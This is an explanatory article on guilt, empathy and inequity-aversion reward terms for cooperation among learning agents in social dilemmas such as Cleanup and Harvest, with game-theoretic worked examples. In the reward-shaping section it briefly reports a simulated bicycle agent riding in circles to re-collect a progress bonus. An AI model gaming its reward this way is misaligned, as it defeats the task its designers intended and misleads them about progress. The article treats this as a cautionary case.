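# Guilt, empathy and inequity-aversion rewards for cooperation among learning agents

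## Social dilemmas and agents that learn from reward

Guilt, empathy and inequity-aversion rewards are terms added to the reward an artificial agent learns from, so that it depends partly on how other agents are doing or on what they expected. Researchers add them because agents that learn only from their own earnings often leave everyone worse off. This happens in social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by defecting, or fears being exploited, even though all do better if all cooperate. Shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals are the usual examples. Economists and psychologists have long studied how people behave in such situations, and computer scientists now put learning programs into small video games with the same structure.

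### Learning from reward, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action, given what it observes. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37. The agent isn't told the rules of the game and learns only from what followed its past actions.

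The simplest way to have several agents learn at once is to make them independent learners. Each learns only from its own experience and reward, and treats the others as part of the environment. But the others' behavior changes as they learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes one player's learning as appearing to the other as a "non-stationary environment". An action that earned a high reward ten thousand episodes ago may earn a low one now because another agent's policy has changed. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, so its usual convergence guarantees don't apply here.

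Independent learners do sometimes converge on fixed strategies. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) note in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that when this happens, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium isn't guaranteed to be good for the players, and some are terrible for everybody.

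### Greed and fear in three small games

The smallest social dilemmas have two players who simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The four payoffs are conventionally labeled by letter. Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker).

Leibo and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of two further inequalities, called greed and fear, holds. The condition 2R > T + S means that steady cooperation gives a higher reward than taking turns exploiting each other. Greed is T > R, meaning that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher reward than cooperating with one. Fear is P > S, meaning that defecting against a defector gives a higher reward than cooperating with one. These names describe the rewards and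 don't imply that the agent feels greed or fear.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Equilibria without randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes | both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does: 4 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. So both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. In Chicken, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, which scores 1 rather than 0, so the question is which player will give in.

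The Stag Hunt differs from the other dilemmas because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so neither player has a reason to leave it. Independent learners still often fail to reach it, and Peysakhovich and Lerer explain why. In their experiments, hunting together gives each player a reward of 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone gives some lower amount g. If a player thinks its partner will hunt with probability p, hunting is at least as good as foraging only when 2p + (1 − p)g ≥ 1, which means p must be at least (1 − g)/(2 − g). This threshold is one half for g = 0 and five sixths for g = −4. Two players who both start below the threshold will forage, see each other forage, and become more confident that hunting is a mistake. A remedy for greed would not help them, because they fail to cooperate out of a lack of confidence in each other.

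### Dilemmas that unfold over time

People overfish a lake through many actions over time, not through a single choice to defect. A Markov game is the standard way to model such behaviour. It has a set of states, and in each state every player receives its own observation, usually a partial one, and chooses an action. Together, these actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A matrix game like those above is a Markov game with a single state.

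In a Markov game, cooperating and defecting are whole policies. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma using two non-overlapping sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. Policies drawn from these sets play each other, and their long-run returns are entered in a two-by-two table as R, S, T and P. If the table satisfies the inequalities for some starting state, the game together with those two sets is a sequential social dilemma. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. Policies that had learned where apples were plentiful or knock-outs were brief rarely fired, and served as the cooperators. Policies that had learned where apples were scarce and knock-outs were long fired often, and served as the defectors. The resulting table was a Prisoner's Dilemma.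 The researchers choose the threshold that separates the two sets, and many policies may belong to neither.

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replace it with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, and the other shows what it earns by defecting. Wherever the defection curve is higher, a self-interested player has an incentive to defect. In a two-player game, the axis has just two points, because the partner either defects or cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection earns more at both points (1 versus 0 if the partner defects, 4 versus 3 if the partner cooperates). In the Stag Hunt, it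 earns more only if the partner defects, which corresponds to fear, and in Chicken only if the partner cooperates, which corresponds to greed.

In a five-player game, R_c[k] and R_d[k] are the earnings of a cooperator and a defector when k of the other four players cooperate. The game is a social dilemma if players earn more when all cooperate than when all defect (R_c[4] > R_d[0]), a cooperator earns more when all the others cooperate than when none do (R_c[4] > R_c[0]), and defecting earns more than cooperating when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both. This notation comes from *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), which found that the first two conditions and greed held when people played Cleanup, a river-cleaning game. Hughes and colleagues had found the same with learning agents.

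To draw such a diagram, researchers first have to create cooperators and defectors. Hughes and colleagues barred some agents from picking apples in sparse patches, or took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. The resulting diagram describes those particular policies, and different cooperators could change the shape of the curves.

Their paper also singles out the intertemporal social dilemma, in which defection brings immediate reward and later harm. More precisely, the policy with the highest return over any short enough stretch of steps is one that defects. This creates a difficulty that the matrix games don't, because the learner has to connect eating an apple now with a bare orchard several hundred steps later, despite everything that it and the other agents did in between.

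### The test games

Most experiments in this field use a handful of games.

Cleanup is a public goods game, in which someone has to give something up to supply a resource that everyone shares. In the standard version, five agents move around a grid that has an apple field and a river in separate places. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing at 40 per cent, the level at which every episode starts. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but it gets no reward for cleaning and has to stay away from the apples to do it.

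Harvest, or Commons Harvest, is a commons game, in which the shared resource already exists and agents are tempted to take too much of it. Eating an apple again gives a reward of 1. An empty spot regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The probability per step is 0.05 with three or more apples, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. Once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, the patch stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

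In Hughes and colleagues' versions of both games, each agent also has a fining beam. A hit reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The original commons game, from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), instead had a time-out beam, which removed the target for 25 steps and did not directly change any agent's reward.

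Coins is a game for two players, each with a colour, on a five-by-five board. In the version in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017), a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so the joint total falls by 1.

The grid-world Stag Hunt, also from Peysakhovich and Lerer, has two agents, two plants and a stag on a board of the same size. A plant gives a reward of 1. If the agents step on the stag together, each gets 5, but an agent that steps on it alone loses g. The stag moves towards the nearer agent.

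Escape Room is the simplest of these games. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls it ER(N, M), where N is the number of players and M is the number who must pull a lever for the door to open. A player receives a reward of 10 for going through the open door, and −1 for pulling the lever or walking to a closed door. With two players and one needed at the lever, the highest possible total reward is 9, with −1 going to the player who pulls the lever and 10 to the other.

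### Why independent learners fail in these games

When Perolat and colleagues left one agent alone with an orchard, it learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably, which suggests that groups don't fail because their members are unable to learn. Agents in a group at first moved about at random, ate the apples they came across, and did well. From around episode 900 they had become good at finding apples, and the stock collapsed in every episode. At the low point they collected less than half of what they had collected when acting at random. Yields recovered after about episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to knock each other out with the time-out beam, rather than to hold back, so fewer of them were eating at any moment. With the beam switched off, the learned policies were much less sustainable. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*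 (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in Harvest, where the collective reward of independent learners peaked early and then settled well below the peak.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used *SocialJax*, a fast software suite of these games, to compare agents that each learn from their own reward with agents that all learn from one common reward. Mean returns were higher with the common reward: 970 against 0 in Cleanup, 420 against 67 in an open version of Harvest, and 164 against 39 in Coins.

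The reasons for failure differ from game to game. In Cleanup the reason is greed, but there is also a start-up problem. Apples in Guo and colleagues' version grow only if at least three cooperators work on the river, so an agent that tries a little cleaning by itself sees no benefit. Their diagram for Harvest shows fear. An agent does best by holding back if all the others do, but a single defector who strips the patches lowers everyone's return, and then holding back is pointless. This does not fit well with the textbook account of the commons, in which taking more is the better choice whatever others do. Part of the explanation may be that the cooperators used for the diagram had learned to leave apples standing, which kept regrowth fast for themselves.

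In Coins, taking the other player's coin lowers that player's score, which an independent learner cannot see. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that selfish training ended with both players grabbing every coin they could, for an average of 2 points each per game, compared with 68 for pairs trained on the joint total. In Escape Room, the independent learner misses a benefit to others instead of a harm, because pulling the lever lowers the puller's reward but raises another agent's. Yang and colleagues' independent learners either stayed put or walked to the closed door, and the group's return was negative. In the grid-world Stag Hunt, cooperation fails because of chance encounters during early exploration. The agent being chased is more likely to run into the stag, usually while its partner is elsewhere, so it learns to keep away.

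Greater general intelligence does not solve the problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Each team consisted of five copies of the same model, which could keep notes from one trial to the next. Every team eventually exhausted the orchard, even that of the strongest model, whose notes discussed the dilemma explicitly. In mixed teams, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean, to its own disadvantage, but could not prevent the orchard's depletion, which is consistent with the view that a few defectors can spoil Harvest.

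### Measuring how a group does

For one agent the return is an adequate score. For a group no single number will do, and researchers report several.

Collective return is the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode, where extrinsic reward means what the game itself pays, without any social term. (Some papers divide it by the length of the episode.) Equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of how unevenly a total is divided. With Rᵢ for the return of agent i and N agents,

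E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one agent takes everything, so 0.5 is the lowest possible score for two agents but a middling one for five. The formula assumes that returns are not negative, but fines of 50 can make them negative. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, a group that eats steadily scores about 500, and one that strips the orchard early scores far lower.

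Equality is easy to overrate as a measure of success, because agents can be equal when they all earn little reward. In the Harvest experiments of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, every method scored high on equality, including those whose collective reward had collapsed.

Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it depends on both the total and how evenly it is divided. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds 1 to each return before taking the mean and subtracts 1 afterwards, so that a single zero return does not make the whole score zero. Suppose the two agents in one group earn 10 and 0, and the two in another earn 4 each. The unequal group has the higher collective return, 10 against 8, but the lower Nash welfare, √(11 × 1) − 1 ≈ 2.3 against √(5 × 5) − 1 = 4.

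The same disagreement appears in real experiments. Mohamed and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Cleanup. Their most productive group, which used one kind of social term, ate about 1,530 apples but had a Nash welfare of only 70. Two agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest agent earned nothing for the whole run. A group with a different social term ate about 12 per cent fewer apples but shared the cleaning almost evenly, and its Nash welfare was 270. These scores use each agent's average over many episodes, so agents that took turns cleaning the river would also have counted as equals.

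## Three social motives in one Prisoner's Dilemma

Economists devised most of the social terms that researchers add to learning agents' rewards. They wanted to explain why people in experiments turn down unfair offers, or cooperate when selfishness would pay better. A player might care how much its partner earns, how its own earnings compare with its partner's, or whether its partner gets what the partner expected. These three motives lead to similar behaviour towards a trusting, cooperative partner, but to quite different behaviour towards one who defects.

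A single Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, is enough to show this. Two selfish players both defect and get 1 each. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the player's own payoff and xⱼ is its partner's.

### The three formulas

The simplest motive adds a share of the partner's payoff to the player's own:

Uᵢ = xᵢ + w·xⱼ

Here w is the prosocial weight. A player with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 1 values its partner's payoff as much as its own, and one with a negative w is spiteful. The weight doesn't depend on who is richer or what anyone expected. Some economists let it vary. In *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, gratitude makes a player value the other's payoff, and resentment makes it want to reduce that payoff. In the calculations below, w is fixed.

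Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted a single model for a confusing set of results. People shared fairly when two of them bargained, yet acted selfishly in competitive markets. They mostly stopped paying into a common pool by the last round, but not if they could punish free riders. Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they themselves are behind:

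Uᵢ = xᵢ − α·max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The α term penalizes an agent for earning less than its partner (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and the β term penalizes it for earning more (advantageous inequity aversion). With more than two players, each penalty is an average over all the other players.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to its partner. At β = 1 it would throw a dollar away to reduce its lead, which they consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar to reduce its partner's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

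This utility can be rearranged into a weighted sum. A player who is ahead gets (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ, so it gives its partner's payoff positive weight, as an altruist would. A player who is behind gets (1 + α)xᵢ − αxⱼ, so it gives its partner's payoff negative weight, as a spiteful player would. Fehr and Schmidt give an example in which several proposers compete to make the best offer to one responder, and the winner may then withdraw its offer and wipe out everyone's gains. An inequity-averse proposer might withdraw when facing a lopsided split, but an altruist never would.

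Guilt aversion starts from expectations instead. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, a player lets its partner down if the partner earns less than it expected before play, as a result of the player's choice. Suppose the partner expects Eⱼ, given its own planned move and its beliefs about the other player. Its shortfall is Dⱼ = max(0, Eⱼ − xⱼ). A player feels guilty only for the part it could have prevented, so Battigalli and Dufwenberg subtract the smallest shortfall that any of its moves would have produced:

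Uᵢ = xᵢ − θ·(Dⱼ − min Dⱼ)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the subtracted part is always zero, because cooperating gives the partner at least what it expected. The penalty is then θ times the shortfall. The player can't observe Eⱼ, though, and has to act on a belief about what its partner believes. (A learning agent has to form that belief from experience.)

Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this simple guilt. They also define guilt from blame, where a player minds how much others think it meant to let them down. Suppose Ann and Bob can each steal Cleo's two dollars. If only one of them steals, Cleo can't tell who took her money, so the thief may bear only half the blame. With θ between 1 and 2, simple guilt is enough to keep both from stealing, but guilt from blame isn't. In a two-player game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is nobody else to suspect, so both kinds of guilt give the same pure-strategy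 equilibria.

### Working through the game

The table shows what each outcome is worth to a player with each motive. C stands for cooperating, D for defecting, and the player's own move comes first. The guilt column assumes that the partner is certain the player will cooperate, so a cooperating partner expects 3 and a defecting partner expects 5.

| Moves | Payoffs | Weighted sum | Inequity aversion | Guilt aversion |
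|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 3 + 3w | 3 | 3 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 − 5β | 5 − 3θ |
| C, D | 0, 5 | 5w | −5α | 0 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 1 + w | 1 | 1 − 4θ |

With the weighted sum, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better once w > 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so cooperating is better once w > 1/4. A player needs less altruism to cooperate with a defector because choosing cooperation over defection then lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4. With a cooperator, the same choice lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 3.

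Between the two thresholds the game becomes Chicken, so unless the players randomize, one gets 5 and the other gets 0. Moderate altruism on both sides therefore leads to exploitation, though it raises the total payoff from 2 to 5. Above 2/3, cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Two such players both cooperate, but a selfish partner can get 5 every time by defecting against either of them.

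An inequity-averse player facing a cooperator gets 3 from cooperating and 5 − 5β from defecting, so it cooperates when β > 0.4. Facing a defector, it gets −5α from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects for any α ≥ 0. If both players have β > 0.4, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013) show in *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* that this happens in any Prisoner's Dilemma if both players' β is high enough. The threshold is (T − R)/(T − S), which is 2/5 here.

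So the player doesn't give in to a defector, but it may also fail to cooperate with another player just like itself. Suppose β = 0.6 and the player thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then the better choice only if p is at least (1 + 5α)/(2 + 5α). This threshold rises with α, so a player that dislikes being behind is warier of cooperating. The threshold is one half with α = 0, 0.8 with α = 0.6 (the lowest value that Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions allow for this β), and about 0.92 with α = 2.

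Duffy and Muñoz-García also describe how letting one player move first avoids the problem. If the second player has β > 0.4, it will match the first player's move. The first player then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it will cooperate even if it is entirely selfish.

A guilt-averse player's choice depends on what its partner expects. If the partner cooperates and counts on cooperation, it expects a payoff of 3. Defecting would leave the partner with 0, so the player compares 3 from cooperating with 5 − 3θ from defecting, and cooperates if θ > 2/3. If the partner plans to defect but counts on the player to cooperate, it expects 5. Defecting would leave the partner with 1, a shortfall of 4, so the player compares 0 from cooperating with 1 − 4θ from defecting, and cooperates if θ > 1/4. The player therefore cooperates at a lower θ with a partner who plans to exploit it than with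 one who plans to cooperate.

This exploitation is also an equilibrium. The exploited player expects 0 and gets 0, so the exploiter lets nobody down and feels no guilt, however large its own θ is. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that, in games without chance moves, strong enough guilt can support any outcome if every other outcome would leave at least one player worse off. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, and their proof shows that any θ above 2/3 is enough to support it. One player exploiting the other also meets the condition, because every other outcome gives the exploiter less than 5.

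Guilt has less effect when the partner is less sure that the player will cooperate. If the partner assigns this a probability of q, the thresholds rise to 2/(3q) against a cooperator and 1/(4q) against a defector. At q = 0, no amount of guilt is enough to make the player cooperate. If both players expect defection, each expects a payoff of 1 and gets it, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any θ. In *Simple guilt and cooperation*, Peeters and Vorsatz find that this holds for Prisoner's Dilemmas in general, and that a cooperative equilibrium appears once guilt passes a threshold.

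| Motive | Cooperating is best against a cooperator | Cooperating is best against a defector | Equilibria without randomizing, if both players are above both thresholds that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | never | both defect |
| Weighted sum | w > 2/3 | w > 1/4 | both cooperate |
| Inequity aversion | β > 0.4 | never | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Guilt, if the partner expects cooperation | θ > 2/3 | θ > 1/4 | both cooperate, both defect, or one exploits the other |
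| Guilt, if the partner expects defection | never | never | (as above) |

The numbers are similar for two reasons. An inequity-averse player who is ahead weighs its partner's payoff β/(1 − β) times as heavily as its own, which is 2/3 when β = 0.4. And if the partner fully expects cooperation, its shortfall is the full amount it loses when the player defects, so θ has the same effect as w. An observer who saw only how players treat trusting cooperators could not tell the three motives apart.

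### One selfish player among several

Inequity aversion sustains cooperation less reliably in groups. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game in which each of n players decides how much of its money to put into a common pool, and each dollar contributed returns an amount a to every player. Because a is between 1/n and 1, contributing benefits the group but loses the contributor money. A player with a + β < 1 never contributes. If there are k such players and k/(n − 1) > a/2, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

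With four players and a = 0.4, a single player with β below 0.6 is enough to stop all contributions. Even if the others care a great deal about fairness, contributing would leave them with less than the free rider, and the α penalty makes that worse for them than contributing nothing.

If players can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, α works the other way. Punishing a free rider narrows the payoff gap, so a player who hates being behind will do it even at a loss. One such player can be enough to keep a group of selfish players contributing, provided that punishing takes little enough of its payoff and its β is high enough that it contributes too. This fits the laboratory results that Fehr and Schmidt collected. Without punishment, 73 per cent of people contributed nothing in the final round, while in an experiment with punishment roughly 80 per cent contributed everything.

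### Two quantities called guilt

Many authors call advantageous inequity aversion "guilt". Duffy and Muñoz-García describe α as envy of a partner's higher payoff and β as guilt over earning more. Hughes and colleagues, who gave the formula to learning agents, call the two terms "reductionist models" of envy and guilt. However, β multiplies the gap between two payoffs, while θ multiplies the gap between a payoff and an expectation. The label is still natural enough, since people who come out ahead at someone else's expense often feel guilty.

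Either penalty can be large when the other is zero. Suppose a player defects against a cooperator who expected defection. The payoffs are 5 and 0, so the inequity penalty is 5β, but the guilt penalty is zero because the partner expected 0. If a player instead defects against a defector who expected 5, both get 1. The inequity penalty is then zero, but the guilt penalty is 4θ because the partner got 4 less than expected. A player can also incur guilt and envy penalties together, when its partner gets less than expected but still more than the player does.

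The two also need different information. An inequity-averse agent only needs to see what everyone earned, while a guilt-averse agent must estimate what others think it will do, which psychologists call theory of mind. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. The simpler requirement is a practical advantage for inequity aversion, and it also means that a partner cannot change the penalty just by seeming to expect more.

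It is hard to tell which motive leads people to cooperate. Peeters and Vorsatz found in laboratory Prisoner's Dilemmas that people cooperated more when they believed that their partner would cooperate and that their partner expected them to cooperate. This fits guilt, but the two beliefs were highly correlated, and an inequity-averse player also cooperates only if it is confident that its partner will.

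Stringhi's *Guilt and Fairness* (2026) used a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then share the gains or keep them. Guilt aversion and inequity aversion predict opposite changes in sharing when the first player's stakes rise. The Prague University of Economics and Business's *Management Summary Research Study "Guilt and Fairness"* (2026) reports that raising those stakes cut sharing from 44.1 to 20.3 per cent among the 128 participants, as inequity aversion predicts. This is good evidence against guilt as the main motive in that game, but perhaps not conclusive, because the second players also came to think that less was expected of them. Their average estimate fell from 0.35 to 0.20 in Stringhi's figures, which would give a guilt-averse person less reason to share.

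Inequity aversion also has trouble describing individuals. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same people play four games and estimated their α and β. Tests on individuals could give very different results from tests on the group as a whole. Designers of artificial agents avoid this problem because they set the weights themselves.

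### Why these terms are not ordinary reward shaping

Programmers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts how a learner on a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards its goal and started riding in circles, collecting the bonus again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The programmer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number, such as a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

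F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Riding in a circle no longer pays, because the agent loses on the way out what it gained on the way in. Over a whole run, each state's potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. Every policy's return changes by that same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus for moving between states is sure to have this property, unless one knows more about the environment.

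*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several agents, showing that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. It can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In the paper's test game, two agents could take a safe reward of 9, or try to match each other's actions, for 10 if they succeeded and −10 if they failed. Without shaping, they reached the best outcome 72 per cent of the time. A well-chosen potential raised this to 100 per cent, and a badly chosen one lowered it to 0, with the agents taking the safe option instead. With a bonus that was not potential-based, the agents learned to mismatch and lose 10, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

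Potential-based shaping mainly affects how fast a single agent learns, but it can also help a group coordinate. This might be enough to get agents to cooperate in a Stag Hunt played over many steps, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. It cannot do so in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium and faster learning only gets the agents there sooner.

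The social terms change the equilibria, which a potential-based bonus cannot do. In the game above, w = 0.5 removes mutual defection as an equilibrium and β = 0.5 adds mutual cooperation. But the agents no longer maximize their payoffs in the original game. An agent with β = 0.5 accepts a payoff of 3 when it could get 5, which a selfish agent would not do.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their guilt penalty as reward shaping and show that it can leave mutual cooperation as the only pure-strategy equilibrium of a Stag Hunt. This is compatible with Battigalli and Dufwenberg's proof that guilt never removes a pure-strategy equilibrium in simultaneous games without chance moves, because the two results rest on different assumptions about beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues fix the partner's expectation above what the partner would earn if both players gave up on the stag. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's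 equilibria, expectations have to be correct, so two players who both expect to give up are not let down when they do. Guilt can therefore move learning agents out of a bad equilibrium, but only while they still believe that others expect better of them.

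## Inequity aversion when rewards arrive at different times

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares players' earnings at the end of a game. Agents in Cleanup or Harvest earn rewards over 1,000 steps, and two agents rarely eat an apple on the same step, so it isn't obvious which numbers to compare. Hughes and colleagues proposed an answer in 2018, and researchers still use their agents as a baseline.

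### A running score for each agent

The simplest method, comparing rewards at each step, would penalize agents for taking turns. Suppose one agent eats an apple on every even step and another on every odd step. They earn the same overall, but on each step one of them is ahead by 1, the same gap as between an agent that eats on every step and one that never eats.

Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a reward trace instead, which is a running sum of its past rewards in which older rewards count less:

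eⱼᵗ = γλ·eⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

Here rⱼᵗ is agent j's extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second factor that makes the trace fade faster. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used the same two games and set the product γλ to 0.975, and the examples below use that value. Eating an apple adds 1 to the agent's trace, and this contribution fades to about 0.5 after 27 steps and 0.08 after 100. The traces of the two agents that take turns settle near 20 and stay about half a point apart. The gap between the agent that always eats and the one that never does grows towards 40.

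The agent's reward for learning, which the paper calls its subjective reward, is its extrinsic reward minus two penalties:

uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

The sums run over the other N − 1 agents. As in the economic model, α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. The last term of the published equation has a misprint that compares agent j's trace with itself. The form used here is the correction given in *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026). An earlier draft of *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) multiplied each trace by the agent's current reward, so there was no penalty on a step when nobody earned anything. In the final version, an agent that is ahead continues to be penalized until the gap closes.

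Each agent also observes every agent's trace at each step, so its policy can depend on who is ahead. This is possible only because the designers give each agent information about the others' rewards.

### How heavy the penalties are

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The β value is small, but it multiplies a sum of many rewards.

Suppose five agents play Cleanup. Three eat an apple on every step, while the other two clean and eat nothing. An eater's trace tends to 40. It is 40 ahead of each cleaner and level with the other eaters, so its average lead over the other four agents is 20. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 1 per step, which cancels the reward from the apple. A cleaner is 40 behind each eater and level with the other cleaner, so its average shortfall is 30. With α = 5, its penalty would be 150 per step, far more than it could earn by eating.

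But an eater's penalty continues after it stops eating, because its trace takes time to fade. Whether another apple is worth eating depends on the sum of all the later penalties that the apple causes. For an agent that stays ahead of everyone, these add up to 0.05 × 40 = 2. In Fehr and Schmidt's one-shot terms, this agent has a β of 2, although they thought that even a β of 1 was very implausible for a person. The agent will therefore give up its own apples to reduce its lead, even though the designers' weight of 0.05 looks mild.

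Discounting weakens this effect slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99, one more apple causes about 0.36 in penalties for each agent that is behind. Eating is still worthwhile for an agent with two others behind it (0.72 in penalties), but not for one with three behind it (1.08). In the example, each eater is ahead of two cleaners and so gains slightly from eating. If a third agent went to clean, the remaining two eaters would do better to leave some apples uneaten. The figures depend on how quickly the trace fades and on whether the gaps between agents persist.

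### Three games with a button

Hughes and colleagues first tested whether their agents would behave as the economic model predicts in simple situations. In the Dictator game, a standard laboratory experiment, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give a stranger. A selfish person would give nothing, but most people offer between 10 and 50 per cent. Hughes and colleagues built three small, similar games in which two agents are in separate rooms and one has a button that affects the other.

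| Game | Apples at the start | Effect of the button | Agents that pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | all in the left room | moves the left agent's uneaten apples to the right room | averse to being ahead |
| Give apples | twice as many in the left room as in the right | adds apples to the right room and leaves the left agent's supply alone | averse to being ahead |
| Take apples | twice as many in the left room as in the right | lets the right agent remove the left agent's uneaten apples | averse to being behind |

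Ordinary learning agents, which had nothing to gain from any of the buttons, behaved selfishly. Agents with a β penalty pressed significantly more often in the first two games, even in Dictate apples, where pressing could only reduce their own harvest. The button in that game moves only the apples the agent hasn't eaten yet, so the agent can choose how much to share by choosing when to press. In Take apples, agents with an α penalty destroyed the richer agent's apples and gained none themselves.

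So the trace preserves both sides of Fehr and Schmidt's model, including the spiteful one. But these games are much easier than Cleanup or Harvest, because the button takes effect immediately and a single press determines the outcome.

### What happened in Cleanup and Harvest

In the main experiments, groups of five agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard deep reinforcement learning method. Each agent's neural network outputs a policy and an estimate of its expected return. Learning makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than estimated. Twenty-four copies of each agent played in parallel to supply experience. Every agent saw only a 15-by-15 window around itself. The researchers compared ordinary A3C agents with agents averse to being ahead or averse to being behind.

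The two aversions worked in different games. In Cleanup, agents averse to being ahead cleaned more, and their collective return rose well above that of ordinary agents. Groups of five found solutions in which two agents regularly removed large amounts of waste. This required enough agents to have the aversion, and according to the paper, they need a homogeneous population to achieve cooperation. Aversion to being behind did not increase cooperation in Cleanup.

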